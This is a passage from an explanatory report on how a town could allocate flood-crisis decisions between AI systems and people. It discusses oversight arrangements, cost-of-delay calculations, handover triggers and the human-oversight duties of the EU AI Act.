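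Reviewers can also write down their own judgement before they see the AI's. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case first seems to reduce the AI's influence on them, although people like such systems less. An officer who writes "possible breach" before opening the forecast at least has something to compare it with. This takes time, so it is better suited to deciding each hour whether the town's account of events is still right than to handling 300 boat requests.

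A further method, conformal prediction, has the machine offer a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers choose an acceptable error rate α, and the method makes the set large enough that:

Pr(the correct answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

If the set contains one answer, the machine can act on it. If it contains several, a person chooses among them. Sterz and colleagues cite experiments in which people made more accurate decisions on certain tasks when they had to choose from such a set. These results are more encouraging than the drone study. But the guarantee, like calibration, holds only for cases that resemble those the developers used to set up the method. On the levee night, the set might contain "close the gate" and "leave it open", when the officer first needs to send someone to look at the bank.

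## Which crisis decisions may be automated, and which should people make?

The council can decide before the flood which choices to automate. It needs different rules for different decisions, because pumps may have to start within seconds, while a decision to evacuate the hospital may leave an hour for discussion. Sharma and Pursiainen therefore assign different infrastructure tasks to each of their four oversight arrangements.

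| Arrangement | Tasks | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Balancing electrical loads within milliseconds, stopping electrical failures from spreading | People are physically too slow |
| Human-on-the-loop | Steady operation, and maintenance based on predictions of when equipment will fail | The system is stable, but it may misread a physical fault |
| Human-in-the-loop | Restoring a service or reconfiguring a network | An error could do major physical, social or environmental harm |
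| Human-in-command | Managing unexpected crises and recovering from disasters | The trade-offs require political, legal and ethical accountability |

Sharma and Pursiainen also apply the scheme to robots in different sectors. In hospitals, where errors can kill, human approval is the default. Robots that inspect pipes, tunnels and dams can work under supervision, and a person has to approve only interventions that could affect safety or the service. The spacecraft example shows that uncertainty alone doesn't settle who should decide. Sharma and Pursiainen describe the uncertainty in space as extreme, yet they accept full automation for routine operation there, presumably because signals take so long to arrive.

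Sharma and Pursiainen list other criteria, such as the complexity of the task, the load on the operator's attention and the law, but they don't explain how to weigh them, so two engineers could apply the scheme to the same floodgate and choose different arrangements. A town could use the scheme to plan a drill, but Sharma and Pursiainen argue for it from earlier literature and technical standards and did not test it. SAPEA found no evidence yet on which levels of control are adequate for different crisis applications, although researchers have studied the question for weapons, automated vehicles and health care.

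The standard ISO/IEC TS 8200 deals with whether people can observe an AI system, take control from it and verify in advance that they can do so. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers the use of non-AI safety devices with AI-controlled equipment. For example, a learned program might set a pump to its most efficient speed, while a simple thermal switch protects the motor from overheating. Sharma and Pursiainen conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the system, interrupt it and take control in time.

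### Comparing errors with the cost of delay

A rough calculation makes the choice less arbitrary. It rearranges the earlier test of whether the floodgate should wait for the duty officer. If p and q are the chances that the machine and the person choose wrongly, W is the cost of a wrong choice and D the cost of the delay, it is cheaper on average to let the machine decide if:

p × W < q × W + D

Two examples with invented numbers, in arbitrary cost units, show how this works. A grid operator sheds load by disconnecting some customers to keep power on for the rest, and a delay of seconds can bring down much more of the grid. People deciding whether to evacuate a hospital usually have time to consult, but moving intensive care patients can kill them, and so can leaving them in a building without power.

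| | Shedding electrical load | Evacuating a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's chance of error | 2% | 10% |
| Person's chance of error | 1% | 5% |
| Cost of an error | 500 | 1,000 |
| Cost of delay | 100 | 2 |
| Expected cost if the machine decides | 0.02 × 500 = 10 | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 |
| Expected cost if a person decides | 0.01 × 500 + 100 = 105 | 0.05 × 1,000 + 2 = 52 |

Although the person makes half as many errors as the machine in both cases, the machine should shed the load and the person should decide whether to evacuate the hospital. Neither result depends on the exact loss from delay. A person would be the better choice for shedding load only if the delay caused a loss of less than 5 units, and the machine would be the better choice for the evacuation only if the delay caused a loss of more than 50.

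An organisation can also reduce the harm from delay while leaving the decision to a person. While the hospital's director is still deciding, software could print patient lists, request beds at other hospitals and put bus drivers on standby. Staff can cancel all of this within minutes. The director then has to decide only whether to move the patients, the one step that nobody can undo.

The rule is crude because it uses one value for the harm of any error. A needless evacuation and a late one harm different patients, and a careful hospital would estimate the probability and harm of each separately.

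### When nobody knows the error rate

Novelty undermines this rule as it did the floodgate test, because p comes from past cases.

The operator may still be able to use the rule, since it only requires knowing whether p is above or below a threshold. With the figures above, the machine remains the better choice for shedding load until its error rate passes 21%, because 0.21 × 500 = 105. People also make more errors in unfamiliar situations. If the person's error rate rose from 1% to 30%, the threshold for the machine would rise to 50%. For the hospital, the machine would need an error rate below 5.2% to become the better choice, and it is unlikely to be more accurate in a new situation than it was in familiar ones.

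But the loss from an error may also change. In the Iberian blackout of 2025, an automatic plan disconnected customers as designed, although disconnecting customers does not correct excessive voltage. Suppose a wrong choice during a spreading failure causes a loss of 5,000 units instead of 500. The person's expected loss is then 0.01 × 5,000 + 100 = 150. The machine's error threshold falls from 21% to 3%, so a machine with a wide margin of safety in ordinary faults would have almost none.

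Handing the decision to a person does not solve this if they have only seconds to act. The remaining option is to limit how much damage a wrong choice can do. A grid operator could let the machine disconnect up to 300 megawatts and require an engineer's approval for more. The town could let a floodgate close, but not open, by itself. Such limits work even if nobody can estimate p, as long as the machine cannot change them and stopping at the limit is not dangerous.

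### Who may choose which district to flood?

Suppose the river is about to overtop the levee, and the town can relieve the pressure by flooding one of two districts. District A has 500 homes worth $400,000 each, and district B has 800 homes worth $150,000 each. Flooding A would destroy $200 million of property, and flooding B would destroy $120 million. Software that minimises financial loss would flood B, while software that minimises the number of flooded homes would flood A. A better forecast would not settle which district to flood, because both programs already use the same prediction of where the water would go.

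The cost-of-delay rule has the same difficulty, since somebody has to decide how much each harm adds to W. SAPEA concludes that people should not refer morally difficult decisions and trade-offs to an AI tool. It argues that many of the values involved are too abstract to formalise, that AI cannot take part in the democratic deliberation by which people settle such conflicts, and that AI may have no mandate to make such choices. The objection about mandate would still apply if a future system reasoned about ethics better than the mayor, because the residents of district B could accept that it had argued well and still ask who gave it the right to flood their homes.

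SAPEA draws here on research into meaningful human control, the idea that people should have real control over a machine and therefore be responsible for what it does. Engineers already define an operational design domain for many systems, which is the range of conditions a system is meant to work in, such as river heights up to five metres. The "moral operational design domain" adds an ethical boundary by covering only what people and the machine together can do and ought to do. Picking a district falls outside it because the gate software can do this but should not. Finding every resident who needs help to leave falls outside it if nobody has recorded who they are, because the software ought to do this but can't.

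A council applying this idea would need to decide for itself which crisis decisions to automate and which to leave to people. A person's signature would also not be enough, since SAPEA notes that human approval preserves a person's authority only if that person can understand and question the machine's advice.

One reply is that human choices can be biased or unaccountable too. A duty officer might spare the district where friends live, perhaps without noticing, and never record a reason. Software is easier to examine because it can be tested on far more cases than an officer can. The council could run its rule on 1,000 simulated floods, and if the rule sacrificed district B in 930 of them, the residents could see this and object.

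A decision does not become legitimate merely because a person made it, and the duty officer is not elected. If the council debated a rule in public, heard both districts and promised compensation, an automatic gate that follows the rule might be more legitimate than an officer who improvises at night. But writing the rule then becomes the political decision, and whoever chooses the data and thresholds holds much of the power. A program that learned from past decisions could also repeat a pattern of flooding the poorer side of the river.

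SAPEA recommends settling the rules for decisions before a crisis and keeping them independent of the forecasting tool. These rules would include the thresholds for acting, the order of priorities and how to count losses. SAPEA cites the trial after the earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, as an example of the legal risk when nobody separates an uncertain forecast from the rule for acting on it. If a forecast gives a 30% chance that a levee will fail, for example, the forecaster should be accountable for that estimate, and the council for deciding that 30% is enough to order an evacuation.

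Rules fixed in advance are least reliable in the events that Howitt and Leonard call crises. The council may have chosen district B because it was mostly farmland then, but 300 evacuees from the next valley may now be sleeping in its school. So the council would do better to set in advance who decides, what they must consider and whom they must consult, rather than which district to flood. There is usually time for this decision, because forecasters can predict a high river hours or days ahead.

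### What counts as high-risk in EU law?

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict duties for others that it classes as high-risk. Its Annex III lists high-risk uses. According to SAPEA, these include systems used to evaluate emergency calls, to dispatch police, firefighters or ambulances or set their priority, and to triage emergency patients (determine whom to treat first). The list also includes AI used as a safety component in road traffic and in utilities such as water and electricity.

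General tools for early warning, situational awareness or predicting risk are not on the list unless they directly affect the dispatch of emergency services or public benefits. In the river town, the ambulance software would be high-risk and the flood forecast would not, even though a wrong forecast could endanger more people. Pump control is harder to classify. A simple switch that starts a pump at a set water level probably doesn't count as AI under the Act. The status of a controller trained on data might depend on whether flood defence counts as part of a water utility.

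The town could not avoid the high-risk category by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement does not affect how a system is classified under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), although a high-risk system needs it to comply. The draft includes a separate section on emergency calls and dispatch.

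The Act exempts AI that member states use for military or national-security purposes. SAPEA interprets this to mean that the Act still covers civil protection unless it clearly operates under a national-security mandate. The Act might then cover a dispatch program after a flood but not after a terrorist attack, even though the injured would need the same protection from a faulty ranking in both cases. SAPEA warns that this gap needs careful oversight so that it doesn't become a loophole.

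### Does the AI Act forbid full automation?

SAPEA writes that Article 14 of the Act explicitly prohibits human-out-of-the-loop systems for high-risk uses, even when time is short, but Sharma and Pursiainen write that the Act does not prohibit fully automated operation.

The legal text is closer to Sharma and Pursiainen's reading. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the wording as of 27 July 2026, contains no explicit ban. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

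- understand the system's abilities and limits and monitor its operation
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each action beforehand. The article requires confirmation before action only in its last paragraph, for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. There would be less need for this rule if every high-risk decision already required human approval.

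A high-risk system may therefore act without prior approval, but people must be able to oversee it. A human-on-the-loop arrangement can satisfy Article 14, but a system that nobody can monitor, override or stop cannot. SAPEA is right about such uncontrolled systems, but its statement is too broad if "fully autonomous" includes every machine that acts before a person approves. A town would be wrong to read Sharma and Pursiainen's sentence as permission to leave ambulance software running with nobody responsible for it, because they add that the Act requires oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

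Very fast machines remain a difficult case. If a device disconnects a power line in 20 milliseconds, nobody can override the decision before it takes effect. Article 14 requires oversight that is "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". People might meet this standard by limiting what the device can disconnect, reviewing its record every week and keeping the ability to switch it off, but regulators or courts would have to decide whether such oversight is effective.

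A safe stop means different things for different systems. If an engineer stops a pump controller during a flood, the street may go under water, so the safe state may be to keep the pumps running at a fixed speed until somebody takes over.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a separate limit. It gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. SAPEA considers this right highly relevant to crisis aid. Software that decided by itself which families receive emergency money might comply with Article 14 of the AI Act and still breach the GDPR.

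The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them for Annex III systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For high-risk AI that falls under EU product-safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. If the town installs dispatch software for the spring of 2027, Article 14 will not yet apply during that flood. The town can still write the same requirements into its contract with the supplier.

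It is also unclear how to check that human oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that the dispatch software has a stop button, but finding out whether a tired dispatcher would notice a wrong ranking takes a trial with dispatchers. SAPEA observes that developers do not consistently build human approval into crisis tools or test it under stress.

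### What the EU's Chief Scientific Advisors recommend

In *Framing the risks and opportunities of AI uses in crisis management*, Ellemers, Izdebski and colleagues (2025) write on behalf of the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which advises the European Commission. According to SAPEA's announcement of a webinar, the Advisors call for an assessment of the risks of AI tools in crisis management, covering cybersecurity, the tools' resilience and Europe's strategic autonomy. They want the assessment to compare AI with other options for each use. They also ask for an inventory of AI tools, particularly those agencies already use.

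The recommendations published with SAPEA's review include these two and four others: that agencies consider the opportunity cost whenever they turn to AI, follow the Advisors' 2022 opinion on strategic crisis management, keep humans at the centre of decision-making, and train staff to use both AI and non-AI tools.

Keeping humans at the centre is too general a principle for a town to use when deciding whether an engineer must approve every change in pump speed. The comparative assessment is more useful because the cost-of-delay rule requires the error rates of both the people and the machine. The rule leaves out opportunity cost, which also matters because the money for the dispatch software might instead pay for another dispatcher on the night shift or a battery for every siren. An inventory would help because a council may not know that its pump supplier added a learned model in the last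 software update. Training with non-AI tools matters most when the network fails, because staff who have never worked from a paper map will get little use from one.

### Five decisions in one flood

The table allocates five decisions for the river town. This plan applies the reasoning above, but no one has tested it. The numbers are only examples, and the town's engineers, doctors and emergency staff would have to set their own and try them in drills. The council is in command in all five cases because it sets the goals and limits before the spring.

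| Decision | Who decides during the flood | What changes control or forces a decision | If communications fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump control | The pumps run themselves and an engineer monitors them (human-on-the-loop) | The engineer takes over if two gauges disagree, or if a pump nears its limit and the water does not fall | A float switch on each pump starts it at a set water level |
| Public warning | The duty officer approves each message (human-in-the-loop) | A prepared warning goes out if two separate sensors indicate a breach and nobody answers within three minutes | Battery-powered sirens sound and crews knock on doors |
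| Ambulance priority | Software ranks the calls and a dispatcher confirms each choice (human-in-the-loop) | If calls wait longer than five minutes, software may send ambulances to the clearest emergencies | Each crew serves a fixed district and sets priorities with a printed card |
| Hospital evacuation | The hospital's director decides, with forecasts and patient lists from software (human-in-the-loop) | A 10% chance of water reaching the generators within six hours obliges the director to decide within 30 minutes | The director decides alone, using a mark on the hospital wall |
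| Deliberate flooding | Authorised elected officials choose, and software only estimates the consequences | Control never passes to software, which has no connection to the gate | A named deputy at the gate follows the council's written instructions |

Pumps suit automation because delay is harmful and the engineer can usually correct a wrong setting within minutes. The engineer has to watch how hard each pump is running as well as the water level, since a pump running hard can hide a leak in the levee.

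The warning needs more care because two alerts do not make a breach certain. For the rare event in the earlier example, two independent alerts raised the probability to only about 24%. The automatic message should therefore ask people to do something easy, such as go upstairs and wait for news. A person should decide whether to order them to drive out over the bridge.

Ambulance priority is the hardest of the five to assign. On the levee night, dispatchers receive more calls than they can review. That is a reason to give the software more control, but the calls are also unlike those in its training data, which makes relying on it riskier. The plan therefore lets the software send an ambulance but not refuse a call or move it down the list. A dispatcher can redirect an ambulance by radio, whereas a caller whom the software wrongly ranked last may go unnoticed. Dispatchers can then spend their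 time on the calls that the software ranked low or could not classify. This is still a compromise, because every ambulance the software sends is unavailable to other callers.

When the hospital's trigger is reached, the director has to decide by a deadline whether to evacuate, and record the reasons for either choice. The evacuation does not start automatically. Without the deadline, a director who hopes the water will stop could easily put off deciding until the roads have closed.

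### How to hand over control

Because a person needs time to take over, the machine has to request a handover before it reaches its limit:

trigger height = limit − rate of rise × (time to notice + time to understand + time to act)

Suppose the pumps can no longer cope when the river reaches 4.8 metres. An engineer needs 5 minutes to notice the alarm, 20 to understand the situation and 15 to act, for a total of 40 minutes. The alarm must therefore sound at 4.6 metres if the river is rising by 0.3 metres an hour, but at 3.8 metres if it is rising by 1.5 metres an hour. An alarm fixed at 4.6 metres would leave the engineer only 8 minutes in the faster flood.

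The machine should keep running in a restricted mode until the engineer confirms the handover, because otherwise nobody may be in control for a time. The engineer should also find out why the alarm sounded before returning control to the machine. If control returned automatically whenever the river fell a centimetre below the trigger, it could switch between the machine and the engineer all night.

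A communications failure needs its own trigger for transferring control. SAPEA recommends fallbacks that work without digital systems, and automation that can reduce its functions and return control to people step by step. Each pump and gate could send the control room a signal every minute, and five missed signals in a row could count as a failure. The control room and the crew at the gate must follow the same rule, or the duty officer may assume that the crew has taken charge while the crew waits for orders.

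If the deputy can't reach anyone and the written instructions don't fit the situation, the gate that floods a district stays shut. This protects the districts behind it but leaves the low streets at risk if the levee fails. Even this default is a political choice, so the council has to adopt it in public, after residents of the low streets have had a chance to object.
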